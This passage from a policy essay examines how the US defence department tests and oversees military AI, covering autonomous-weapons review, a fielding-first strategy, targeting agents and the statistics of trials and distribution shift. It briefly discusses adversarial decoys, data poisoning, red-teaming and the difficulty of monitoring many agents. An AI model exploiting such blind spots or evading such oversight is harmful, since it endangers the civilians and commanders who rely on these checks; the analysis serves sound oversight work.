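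Suppose twenty programmes build on the same model, and it gives a dangerous answer to one request in a thousand. If each programme tries 300 requests, about five will see the fault, most of them only once, and they may take it for a glitch. A team that held all 6,000 results would expect to see it six times and would have a good chance of working out what triggers it.

Integrationists can accept the pooled testing and still reject the gate. The central team can tell all twenty programmes how often the fault occurs, but each programme's own testers have to find out how it affects their mission. A wrong answer does little harm if a mechanic checks it against the manual, but much more if other software acts on it without anyone reading it. This division of labour is sensible, though at present the ordinary process makes nobody responsible for the central testing.

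Congress has accepted part of the argument. Section 1533 of the annual defence act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a cross-functional team to write one assessment framework for AI models across the department. AGORA's public archive entry, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), reproduces the text. The head of CDAO leads the team. Its members include the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, each service's head of acquisitions, and officials from the services, the commands and the Joint Staff, mostly AI and information officers. DOT&E is not on the list, although the Secretary may add other offices.

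The framework must contain performance standards, documentation requirements, test procedures and security rules. The team must also match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use, and design a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models. The law sets these deadlines:

| Date | What the department must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Named lead organisations for different areas of AI use |
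| 1 June 2027 | Finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all major AI systems against it |
| 31 December 2030 | Closed the team, after choosing an office to succeed it |

A legal deadline does not show that anyone has met it, and the framework itself is not due for another six months. The advocacy group ARI welcomes the section in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, arguing that oversight "can't be ad hoc". It is harder to say how much the section will change. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, affects an important information system and supports military operations or the department's other work. That fits a widely used language model better than a drone camera with a few dozen operators. The definition also excludes systems still in development or testing, so the compulsory assessment mostly comes after fielding. The section does not specify what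 happens to a system that does badly. The team could use its approval process to block systems, but Congress has not required it to give anyone that power.

### Evidence from outside the test range

Staff at a test range can measure how often the surveillance drone's camera finds a tank, but they are less likely to notice that one labeller marked every burnt-out hull as a live vehicle, or that the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. To find such faults, somebody has to read the data and experiment with the model, preferably before it reaches an aircraft. This work takes different skills from running a flight trial.

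AI specialists also have gaps in what they can test. The National Academies committee heard about commercial tools that had cut the time to evaluate models for Project Maven from months to hours. These tools checked a model's accuracy in isolation, mostly on images, and did not show how the model performed once it was connected to the rest of the system. A separate office staffed by AI specialists would therefore still need the test range.

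The single assurance case that Kapusta and colleagues propose can include both kinds of evidence. Developers would build it in three phases, which would apply to the drone roughly as follows.

To prepare, the developers write an assurance plan. In it, they describe the mission, the drone, its AI components and foreseeable misuse. They also state their claims, such as that crews will notice when the model fails in fog, and set out how reviewers will accept the case and how the unit will monitor the drone later.

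The Establish phase covers the rounds of testing and fixing that lead to acceptance. An assessment can be a test, an audit, an inspection or a survey, so a review of the labels and a test flight both count as assessments.

In the Maintain phase, the drone stays accepted only while it remains within its stated scope and its risks remain tolerable. The team watches for data drift, collects operators' complaints, tracks which version each unit has and investigates incidents. It treats retraining as a modification. If a finding is serious enough, the team sends the drone back to an earlier phase.

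The framework would take evidence from test plans, not replace them. The assurance plan and the master plan both list activities, responsibilities, schedules and resources, so a programme that wrote them separately would risk duplicating work and would have to keep two versions of the same schedule.

Advocates of separation can use the framework as readily as integrationists can, because it leaves open who accepts the case, and an AI office could do so. They have more reason to object that the developers set the criteria by which everyone else will judge the system. A programme could therefore write itself easy claims and then satisfy them. An outside reviewer could set, or at least approve, the claims at the start, when they are easy to change.

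Integrationists would instead let specialists advise the existing test agencies. A specialist who finds the mislabelled hulls can tell the operational testers, who can then include burnt-out vehicles in the next trial. The shortage of specialists does not obviously favour either side, because a new office and the existing agencies would recruit from the same small group.

### Lawfulness and human control

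Suppose the army arms the drone, and trials show that it attacks one farm vehicle for every fifty tanks. Testers can measure that ratio and how it changes at dusk, but they cannot tell from it whether a commander may lawfully use the weapon near a village, or whether a person with two seconds to cancel an attack is really in control of it.

Weapons lawyers already deal with the first question. Countries that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain, must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its policy requires a similar review. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires this review for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the department intends to buy or modify. The lawyers must consider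 all applicable law, particularly the law of war. They depend heavily on testers, because they cannot judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often and where it fails to do so.

The directive also contains the clearest example of a separate gate. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before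 fielding.

At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there are adequate test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they require that trials have covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, and that the developers have shown they can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. They also require a completed legal review and a monitoring arrangement.

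Small differences in design decide which reviews a weapon needs:

| Version of the drone | Senior review | Legal review under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, marks vehicles for its operator | No | No |
| Armed, attacks only the vehicle its operator picks | No | Yes |
| Armed, intercepts drones attacking a crewed convoy, with an operator who can stop it | No | Yes |
| Armed, searches an area and attacks whatever its model classifies as a tank | Yes, twice | Yes |

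The third version does not need senior review because the directive exempts supervised defence of crewed vehicles and bases, as long as the weapon attacks equipment and has to act quickly against incoming threats. The fourth does not count as semi-autonomous because "tanks" is a class of target, not a specific group that an operator has chosen. If engineers later substantially change its algorithms or targets, it needs both approvals again.

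In the first version, the unarmed drone might send a mistaken sighting to an artillery crew, who could kill the same farmer. The directive would not apply, because it does not cover unarmed platforms or software that is not a weapon system, however much an attack depends on them. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions, which people still disagree about.

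Integrationists need not oppose this gate, because it leaves testing where it was. The directive says the senior approvals supplement other requirements, and it requires rigorous developmental and operational testing whatever the acquisition pathway and whether or not the Pentagon oversees the programme directly. DOT&E and CDAO both sit on the working group that supports the review, but neither has a vote. The officials who do vote are generalists who can reasonably decide how much human control a weapon needs, but are no better placed than a range engineer to spot a bad training set. The legal and technical arguments for a separate regime therefore justify different reviewers, and a single office responsible for both kinds of review would probably do one of them badly.

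### The power to refuse

A programme office that has spent four years and most of its budget on a system has strong reasons to find the evidence good enough. DOT&E can report that the evidence is poor, but it cannot veto early use. By contrast, the directive requires all three officials to approve the weapon, so any one of them can stop it.

The public record does not show that they have used this power much. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a news site, that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review, which by then had existed for seven years. The site suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or the department had waived it. Programmes may also have kept an operator in the design partly to avoid the review, in which case the requirement was working even though no weapon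 had been reviewed.

The directive survives in much the same form, so its waiver still matters. The Deputy Secretary can set the whole review aside "in cases of urgent military need" if any reviewing official requests it. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among several loopholes that the 2023 revision kept from the original 2012 policy. Urgent need is also when testing is most likely to have been rushed and to have missed something. Integrationists can fairly add that every reviewer works for the department that wants the weapon. An AI office inside the Pentagon would be outside the programme but no more independent of the Secretary, and it would lack the legal protection that Congress gave the Director of DOT&E.

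Congress has begun to tighten the arrangement. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act gives legislators more oversight of autonomous weapons and lets them see the department's legal analysis. In June 2026 a Senate committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which would write the senior review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also tries to define human judgement, a phrase the directive leaves vague. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of its target data and the logic behind each target selection. The department would collect failures and near misses in one repository.

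The bill that the committee largely followed (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) covers "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, so it could include the unarmed drone. However, the committee gave DOT&E, rather than a new body, the technical task of ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds.

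The House Armed Services Committee proposed its own programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on DOT&E's deputy directors and on an alternative test pathway for selected programmes, so Congress is also still adjusting the ordinary test system. The senior review remains departmental policy unless an enacted law changes that.

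### What happened with cyber security

The Pentagon has already built a similar regime for cyber security, with a separate approval process that developed alongside operational testing. Before a defence computer system goes into use, assessors check it against a catalogue of security controls, and a senior official then signs an authorisation to operate, accepting the remaining risk.

The separate cyber security regime covers more systems because its requirement does not depend on DOT&E's oversight list. The surveillance drone is probably too small for that list, but it would still need a signature before it joined a military network. A programme manager cannot quietly leave cyber security out of the plan. The catalogue also gave assessors in different services a common vocabulary and a career in applying it, and AI testers do not have either yet.

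The main drawbacks of cyber authorisation were lost time and realism. It is one of the separate review cycles that Kapusta and colleagues blame for repeated tests and near-identical reports. The House Armed Services Committee drafted a section on the accountability of the authorisation process for the fiscal 2026 act. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for the framework behind the process, saying that the old one relied too much on static checklists and manual work.

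A signed authorisation also proved a poor guide to what an attacker could do. GAO reported in 2018 that operational testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in weapons under development, sometimes with fairly simple tools, while programme officials believed their systems were secure. Some of those weapons were unfinished, so the finding does not show that authorisation was useless, but it does suggest that attacking a system reveals different things from checking its controls. DOT&E relies on red teams, specialists who attack a system as an enemy would, and told the National Academies committee that it meant to examine adversarial attacks on AI in a similar way.

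Some AI assurance is already handled as cyber security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) summarises a provision that gave the Secretary 180 days to write a cyber security policy for AI systems. Treating stolen weights and poisoned training data as cyber security problems is sensible, because cyber specialists know how intruders get in. They can help less when a model performs badly in snow without having been attacked.

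An AI gate would also start without a catalogue of controls for assessors to check, which is what made cyber authorisation workable at scale. DOT&E's manual sets no pass marks for AI, and Kapusta and colleagues deliberately prescribe no acceptable level of performance or risk. Until somebody agrees on such standards for at least a few kinds of system, an AI reviewer could refuse a programme only on personal judgement, which the programme would dispute, or because a document was missing. A refusal over a missing document is much easier to defend, but a gate that relied on such refusals would mostly check whether programmes had filled in their data cards.

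## The case for fielding first and testing in use

Data cards take time to fill in, and the officials who now set Pentagon policy consider delay the greater danger. They want less of the established testing and fewer approvals of all kinds. Troops would get a new system early, report what goes wrong and receive a better version within days or weeks. Much of the evidence would therefore come from use.

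Some people outside government also worry about delay. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that falling behind is now a far greater risk than overspending or moving too quickly. But it also warns that reform will fail if it undermines the testing that shows whether new equipment works. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* that the department's access to modern AI was "long overdue", a view that is compatible with testing the AI first.

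### The overhaul of November 2025

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, summed up this view in a speech on 7 November 2025, when he said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something disappointing. Operational risk is the chance that soldiers fail or die on a mission, perhaps because they lack better equipment. Hegseth would buy an "85% solution" now and improve it over time. This trade makes sense while the two risks are separate, but a disappointing purchase can also add to operational risk, for example if a radio jammer fails in combat.

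The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, released the same month, would have the services oversee testing for most programmes and leave DOT&E with the most critical ones. Suppliers with mature products would certify more of their own work. Technical experts would answer to programme leaders and help them reduce the testing a weapon needs for certification and acceptance. The department would also work with Congress on bonuses for managers whose risks turn out well, but these could also reward managers whose weapons have faults that nobody has noticed.

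Supporters of integration would like other parts of the document, which promise more ranges, equipment and testers, more automated testing, and common data standards so that one service can reuse another's results. A draft order described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* also proposed "accredited test pipelines", which would let developers update a system continuously without revalidating all of it.

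### What the January 2026 strategy orders

Hegseth applied the same thinking to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo that the Department of War (2026) dated 9 January. It orders an "AI-first" force and starts seven "pace-setting projects", which range from drone swarms to chatbots for office staff. Many of the orders have deadlines:

| Due | Order |
|---|---|
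| 8 February 2026 | Each service, command and agency names at least three projects to follow the first seven |
| 10 March 2026 | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI staff |
| 9 April 2026 | CDAO sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| 8 July 2026 | Contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" |
| 9 July 2026 | Prospective users give a first demonstration of each of the seven projects |
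| Continuing | The latest commercial models can enter service within 30 days of public release |

None of these deadlines is for a test result, and the memo sets no standard for the July demonstrations, though it directs CDAO to write criteria for robust experimentation. According to the memo, success will depend on "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try a system, developers hear from them within days, and updates go out faster than an enemy can adapt. CDAO must measure how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and those measures will largely decide future funding. Usage is a poor guide to quality if a commander has told the unit to use the tool. Mission impact is a better measure, but the memo doesn't define it or call for counting errors.

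Hegseth goes further in a passage that calls for eliminating "blockers to" several activities, including data sharing, network authorisations, contracting, and test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing itself as an obstacle, although the literal wording targets whatever slows testing down. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memo, also interprets the passage as treating testing as an obstacle.

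The memo also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The board cannot waive the law that requires an operational test before a major weapon enters full production. But the independent test sets in DOT&E's AI manual and the senior review of autonomous weapons are only departmental policy, so on its face the board's authority covers both. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board and also supervises CDAO, so the same official is responsible for AI projects and for waiving the rules that slow them down.

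Hegseth justified all this by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The memo gives no evidence for the comparison.

The memo also changes what the department means by "Responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, traces the older meaning to ethical principles adopted in 2020 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work, which were meant to make systems trustworthy from design through to use. Hegseth's section, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", mainly requires the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. Neither requirement concerns how often a model is wrong in the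 field. The memo tells CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo's directives, though it does not repeal the 2020 principles.

According to the legal commentary, "any lawful use" contracts shift responsibility for managing risk to the government. If so, they strengthen the case for testing, because a supplier that cannot rule out uses it considers unsafe leaves the department to find the dangers itself.

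### When speed saves lives

The argument behind these orders has three premises: delay costs lives, developers can correct software quickly, and realistic data come only from use.

The first premise is often true, but it is easy to overlook because people don't write accident reports when a unit lacks a tool that would have helped it. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, made the case in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee in May. He recalled analysts spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, and said older programmes too often delivered equipment that was already obsolete. He wanted the department to copy Ukraine, which makes millions of cheap drones a year and adapts them as battlefield problems appear.

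Some invented figures show how the first two premises work together. Suppose a tool would save two lives a month and testing would delay it by six months, so waiting would mean 12 more deaths. Suppose also that the tool has a one-in-five chance of a serious fault that testing would catch. Without testing, that fault would cause ten deaths a month until someone found and fixed it.

- If that takes two weeks, fielding first costs one life on average, and the army should not wait.
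- If it takes a year, fielding first costs 24 lives on average, and the army should test.

The fault is the same in both cases, and the break-even point is six months. Weak testing strengthens the case for early fielding, because the break-even point moves to a year if tests would catch only half of such faults.

Logistics software often belongs in the first case. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technical experts who worked beside staff at Transportation Command during the Iran war. A planner who sees a cargo flight listed at the wrong airfield can correct the entry and tell the developer across the room. The error does little harm, and the developer can use the report to improve the next version.

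Fixing a fault quickly helps less when the harm is permanent. Developers might need only a day to fix a model that mistakes buses for missile launchers, but the fix would not undo a strike on a bus. Months of good results may also persuade a unit to stop checking just before a rare fault first appears.

Fast feedback is also sometimes possible without a war. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) described tests of NGC2, the Army's new command network, in which monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Army Cyber Command passed other security findings straight to the developers. During these tests and exercises, soldiers got the quick repairs that Hegseth wants.

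### What troops can and cannot notice

The third premise is partly right. A real enemy invents decoys that testers never thought of, and a large group of users will try things that a small test team would not. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven, the targeting software that grew out of the Pentagon's early work on drone video, had more than 100,000 users by September, twice as many as in January. If each made ten requests a day, a fault that affects one request in a million would appear about once a day.

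Someone still has to recognise an error made in use. The operators of a surveillance drone that flags tanks can count its false flags because they look at each one, but they cannot count the tanks it missed, because nothing drew their attention to those. Their logs would therefore give the model's precision but not its recall, unless another sensor had covered the same ground. Testers on a range can count every missed tank because they placed the tanks there.

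Stanley treats the Iran war as proof that the approach works. He told the subcommittee that CDAO's systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting time from days to seconds. In September he said the strikes took place over 38 days, an average of more than 340 targets a day. He wrote in his testimony that the "question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users.

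His figures count targets, users, data and time, but they include no error rate and no comparison with units that worked without the software. They show that the forces were fast, but not how often they were wrong. Maven is also an odd example of fielding first. Stanley himself attributed its wartime performance to a seven-year effort in which engineers sat with analysts and studied how they worked, and a new system would not have that history.

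### Agent Network

Agent Network, one of the seven projects, is a harder case than logistics software. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. The January memo calls for such agents to help "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) reported in May that the project aimed to put agents into command systems such as Maven.

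The Department of War announced the launch of Agent Network in June, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but they do not select or strike targets on their own. Palantir, which makes Maven, and a newer company, Lumbra, are helping to build the network. In the release, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

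CDAO says on its website that it will establish a framework for agents, then deploy initial targeting agents within the first year. By early December the department did not appear to have published a test plan, a pass mark or a result. It may have good reasons to keep some of this secret. But little binding policy supports the promise, because DOT&E's AI manual excludes generative AI, which the agents very probably use, and the directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only advises a commander.

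Commanders would certainly notice if an agent proposed a strike on their own headquarters. They would be less likely to notice that a plausible option relied on a week-old report, or that the agents had left out an enemy column. They can ignore a bad option on a screen without harm, but if they act on it, they may not learn until weeks later, if ever, that they hit the wrong building.

Fast feedback also depends on someone tracking the agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official unconnected with Agent Network said that following every agent's performance was a major challenge, and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible. Stanley had already counted more than 60,000 agents on the department's general AI platform in May.

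Richard and colleagues agree with Hegseth that some evidence about agents can come only from using them in service, but they attach conditions that his memo lacks. Forces, they say, should field agents in stages and watch for changes in their behaviour. Test evidence should have an expiry date, and somebody should be responsible for the doubts that remain. The decision to field the agents would then remain open to review for as long as they were in use.

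An army could meet some of those conditions by running agents alongside a headquarters staff before anyone relied on them. Officers would plan as usual and later compare their options with the agents'. This would produce realistic data, including some on what the agents had missed, and no strike would depend on the software. However, the officers would have to work without the software's help for several months.

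### Replies from the other two camps

Supporters of integration blame much of the delay on testers joining too late. GAO argued in December 2025 that the test organisations could help programmes deliver faster if they took a proactive role instead of reacting to finished designs. It found that the services' policies and the programme documents it reviewed generally did not reflect the leading practices for doing this. So even if Hegseth is right that testing is slow, he may be wrong to conclude that there should be less of it.

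Some of the delay comes from steps other than operational testing. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, companies say that approval to run AI on classified networks once took 18 months or more and now takes under three months. The department can shorten such waits without dropping field trials, and it already has the urgent-needs pathway for equipment that cannot wait. Even Maven is returning to the ordinary system. In March the Deputy Secretary ordered the department to make it a formal programme by the end of the fiscal year, a status that would normally come with a test plan.

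Advocates of a separate regime worry more about the waivers. The legal commentary argues that the board turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception, and programmes in a hurry will ask for waivers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wants the department to modernise testing and verification before it deploys AI, Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

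The 30-day rule also strengthens the case for central testing, because each programme would have little time to test a new model before using it. One specialist team could test the model in those 30 days and warn every programme about any problems. Advocates of central testing would also let that team withdraw a model that later proved dangerous, but this power would be hard to use in a war. Thousands of people might depend on the model by then, and commanders would reasonably object that switching it off would also lead to deaths.

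## What existing tests can show about a trained model

How long an army should hold back a new system depends partly on how many of its faults testing would reveal. Testers can often estimate that number for a model with a bounded task, such as spotting vehicles or flying an aircraft, because the inputs come from known sensors and testers can check each output against the truth. Checking outputs is much harder with an agent built on a language model. Existing tests work fairly well for bounded models in conditions that testers can stage, but badly for very rare faults and for conditions that nobody thought of.

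### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers run n independent trials of a model and it passes all of them. If its true reliability is R, the chance of such a clean run is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers usually want that chance to be 5% or less, so that a model no better than R would rarely pass by luck. Setting Rⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Rounding up, a clean run has to be this long to show, with 95% confidence, that reliability exceeds a given level:

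| Reliability | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, a tester can get nearly the same answer by dividing three by the tolerable failure rate. Cutting that rate to a tenth makes the test ten times as long.

The formula applies equally to missiles and radios. But engineers can load a metal bracket until it breaks, and if it holds twice its working load, they need far fewer trials to trust it. A trained model seldom has a safety margin they can measure this way, so they rely more on counting successes.

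The rule also rejects many good models. A model that is right 95% of the time exceeds the 90% requirement but has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without a mistake. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need to be right more than 99% of the time. Testers can reject fewer good models by running more trials and allowing some failures. For 90% reliability, 46 trials with at most one failure give the same confidence, as do 61 trials with at most two.

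### The drone in 240 conditions

Those 29 trials cover only one set of conditions. Suppose the army now wants to use the surveillance drone, which marks armoured vehicles for its operator, well beyond the farmland and villages in its first requirement. The army lists four terrains, three kinds of weather, two times of day, and five vehicle types, each with and without camouflage netting. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 240 combinations, or 6,960 trials at 29 per combination. If the range can stage ten trials a day, testing will take nearly three working years.

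Even then they would have shown only 90% reliability, since showing 99% would take 71,760 trials. With so many separate tests, some would also be passed by chance. If the model were only 90% reliable everywhere, about 12 of the 240 combinations would still produce a run with no failures.

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI lists combinatorial testing among the expected methods. The most common version is a pairwise design, in which testers choose trials so that every pair of values appears together at least once, such as snow with woodland, snow with netting, or netting with dusk. Each trial can cover only one of the 20 pairs of terrain and vehicle type, so the design needs at least 20 trials. In this case 20 are enough, because the testers can fit all the other pairs into the same trials.

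Pairwise testing needs far fewer trials, but it relies on faults behaving as they do in ordinary software, where a bad combination of settings tends to cause a crash every time and two settings are often enough to cause it. A trained model might miss 30% of netted vehicles in snow. A single trial of that pair would then succeed 70% of the time, and the testers would not notice the fault. Repeating each of the 20 trials 29 times would help, and the resulting 580 trials would still be only a twelfth of the full programme. But 220 of the 240 combinations would remain untested, so the testers might never see a netted vehicle in snow at dusk.

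Testers can instead fit a statistical model to the trials. They might run each combination twice, for 480 trials in all, and estimate how much each condition raises or lowers the odds of detection. The simplest model has 12 numbers to estimate instead of 240 separate success rates: a baseline, three for terrain, two for weather, one for time of day, four for vehicle type and one for netting. Every snow trial contributes to the estimate for snow, whatever the vehicle. With 160 snow trials and a detection rate near 90%, the estimated overall detection rate in snow would be accurate to about five percentage points either way, although the two trials of any one combination would show almost nothing by themselves.

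This works if performance is smooth. Detection must change gradually between the tested values of conditions such as height or brightness, and the effects of conditions such as snow and netting must combine in a regular way. Suppose the model normally finds 95% of vehicles, which is odds of 19 to 1. If snow halves the odds and netting cuts them to a third, a netted vehicle in snow should have odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance of detection. If the model finds only 20%, the testers will notice, because 80 of their 480 trials combine snow with netting. They can add terms for such pairs, which brings the count to 57 numbers. But if the fault appears in only one of the 240 combinations, they have just two trials in which to see it, and the fitted model will smooth it away.

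How often trained models break the assumption has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot between them. A sensible team would use the fitted model to find weak areas and run its remaining trials there.

### Three hundred pictures from ten flights

All these calculations require independent trials, and pictures from the same flight are not independent. They have the same light, haze and camera focus, and often show the same few vehicles, so if the model misses a tank in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

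Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r. At r = 0, the result on one picture gives no clue to the result on another from the same flight. At r = 1, all the pictures from a flight succeed or fail together. If each flight supplies m pictures, the correlation multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of pictures, n, by that factor gives the number of independent pictures that would carry the same information:

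effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 300 pictures from ten flights, 30 from each, and r = 0.5, the factor is 15.5 and the effective number is about 19. Spreading the same 300 pictures over more flights makes a large difference:

| Flights | Pictures per flight | Effective number | Reliability that 300 correct results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 19 | 86% |
| 30 | 10 | 55 | 95% |
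| 100 | 3 | 150 | 98% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 99% |

The last column is approximate because it applies the zero-failure rule to the effective number. Filming for longer on each flight barely helps. With r = 0.5, ten flights are equivalent to at most 20 independent pictures, even if each flight supplies a million. An advertised test on 300,000 images therefore means little unless the supplier also states how many flights, places and days the images came from.

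Testers also need a value for r. If the model makes no mistakes in a test, the results do not vary, so testers cannot estimate r from that test. They must use a value from earlier trials or assume a cautious one.

### Pictures from a different sensor

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers and testers used and the data a model receives in service. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, gave a much-repeated example in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program performed well under perfect conditions. Its first pictures came from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly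 overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

This is weak evidence. Simpson gave a rough percentage and did not say how many pictures were used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the story which of them lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times has since described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. That matters for the argument over institutions because it means testing worked. Somebody tried a second sensor and found the problem before anyone relied on the program.

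Simpson worried more about the program's confidence. Recognition models usually attach a score to each answer, and testers call a model well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it scores at 90% are correct. On the new pictures, this program's answers had scores of 90%, but only a quarter were correct. In 100 such answers, its users would expect 10 mistakes and get 75. If they double-checked only answers scored below 80%, they would miss most of the mistakes. Testers can easily measure calibration by sorting the test results by score, but a good result holds only for conditions like those in the test.

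A model's average test score can mislead when familiar conditions occur in different proportions in the field. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that the Maven targeting software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then, but the figures illustrate the problem. Suppose a model scores 70% in clear weather and 30% in bad weather. If a quarter of the test pictures show bad weather, it averages 60%. In a winter campaign with bad weather half the time, the same model would average 50%. If testers publish a score for each condition, a commander can recalculate the average for the next campaign.

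No such calculation is possible for a condition missing from the test. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, told Defense One that models become brittle when their training data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Armed forces cannot easily fix this, because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are hard to get. Testers face the same shortage when they collect their own independent pictures. Artificial images can fill some gaps if someone has identified them.

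A model may fail more often in war than in testing because an enemy will look for the conditions in which it fails. A clean run of 299 random trials suggests that the model fails less than 1% of the time. But if it fails whenever a tank has logs tied across the turret, the enemy can tie logs to every tank and raise the failure rate to 100%. The original result would still be correct for the conditions sampled. Testers therefore attack the model themselves with decoys and altered images. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety because the enemy may be more inventive than the testers or have more time.

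### What a simulator adds

A simulator can stage thousands of encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous or expensive to fly. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) gives the usual reason for relying on simulators in air combat, which is that learning agents need a lot of data, and data from real aircraft is scarce, costly to gather and often classified. It adds that an agent will lose more of its skill in real flight if the simulator crudely modelled the aircraft, its sensors or its weapons.

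Running a simulation more times does not make it more realistic. If a model succeeds in 99% of 100,000 simulated sightings, the sampling error is only about 0.06 percentage points. But if the simulated images are cleaner than real ones, the measured success rate could still be eight points too high.

Accreditation is meant to catch this, though it covers only a stated part of the operating envelope. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires the operational test agency to decide at the start what the simulation has to match and how much uncertainty is acceptable for the intended use. Engineers then repeatedly predict a result, test it live and refine the simulation. They must also review a simulation that passed earlier checks before using it for a new purpose.

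When the system under test is a trained model, testers have to check that the model responds to the simulation as it would to real scenes, as well as that the simulation looks right to people. An experienced pilot might accept a simulated snowfield that lacks the faint sensor noise the model depends on. A good check is to film 50 real scenes, rebuild them in the simulator and run the model on both. If the model finds 45 vehicles in the real scenes and 49 in the simulated ones, the simulator is too easy. If it finds 45 in each but misses different vehicles, the matching totals are partly a coincidence, and testers cannot use the simulator to find where the model is weak.

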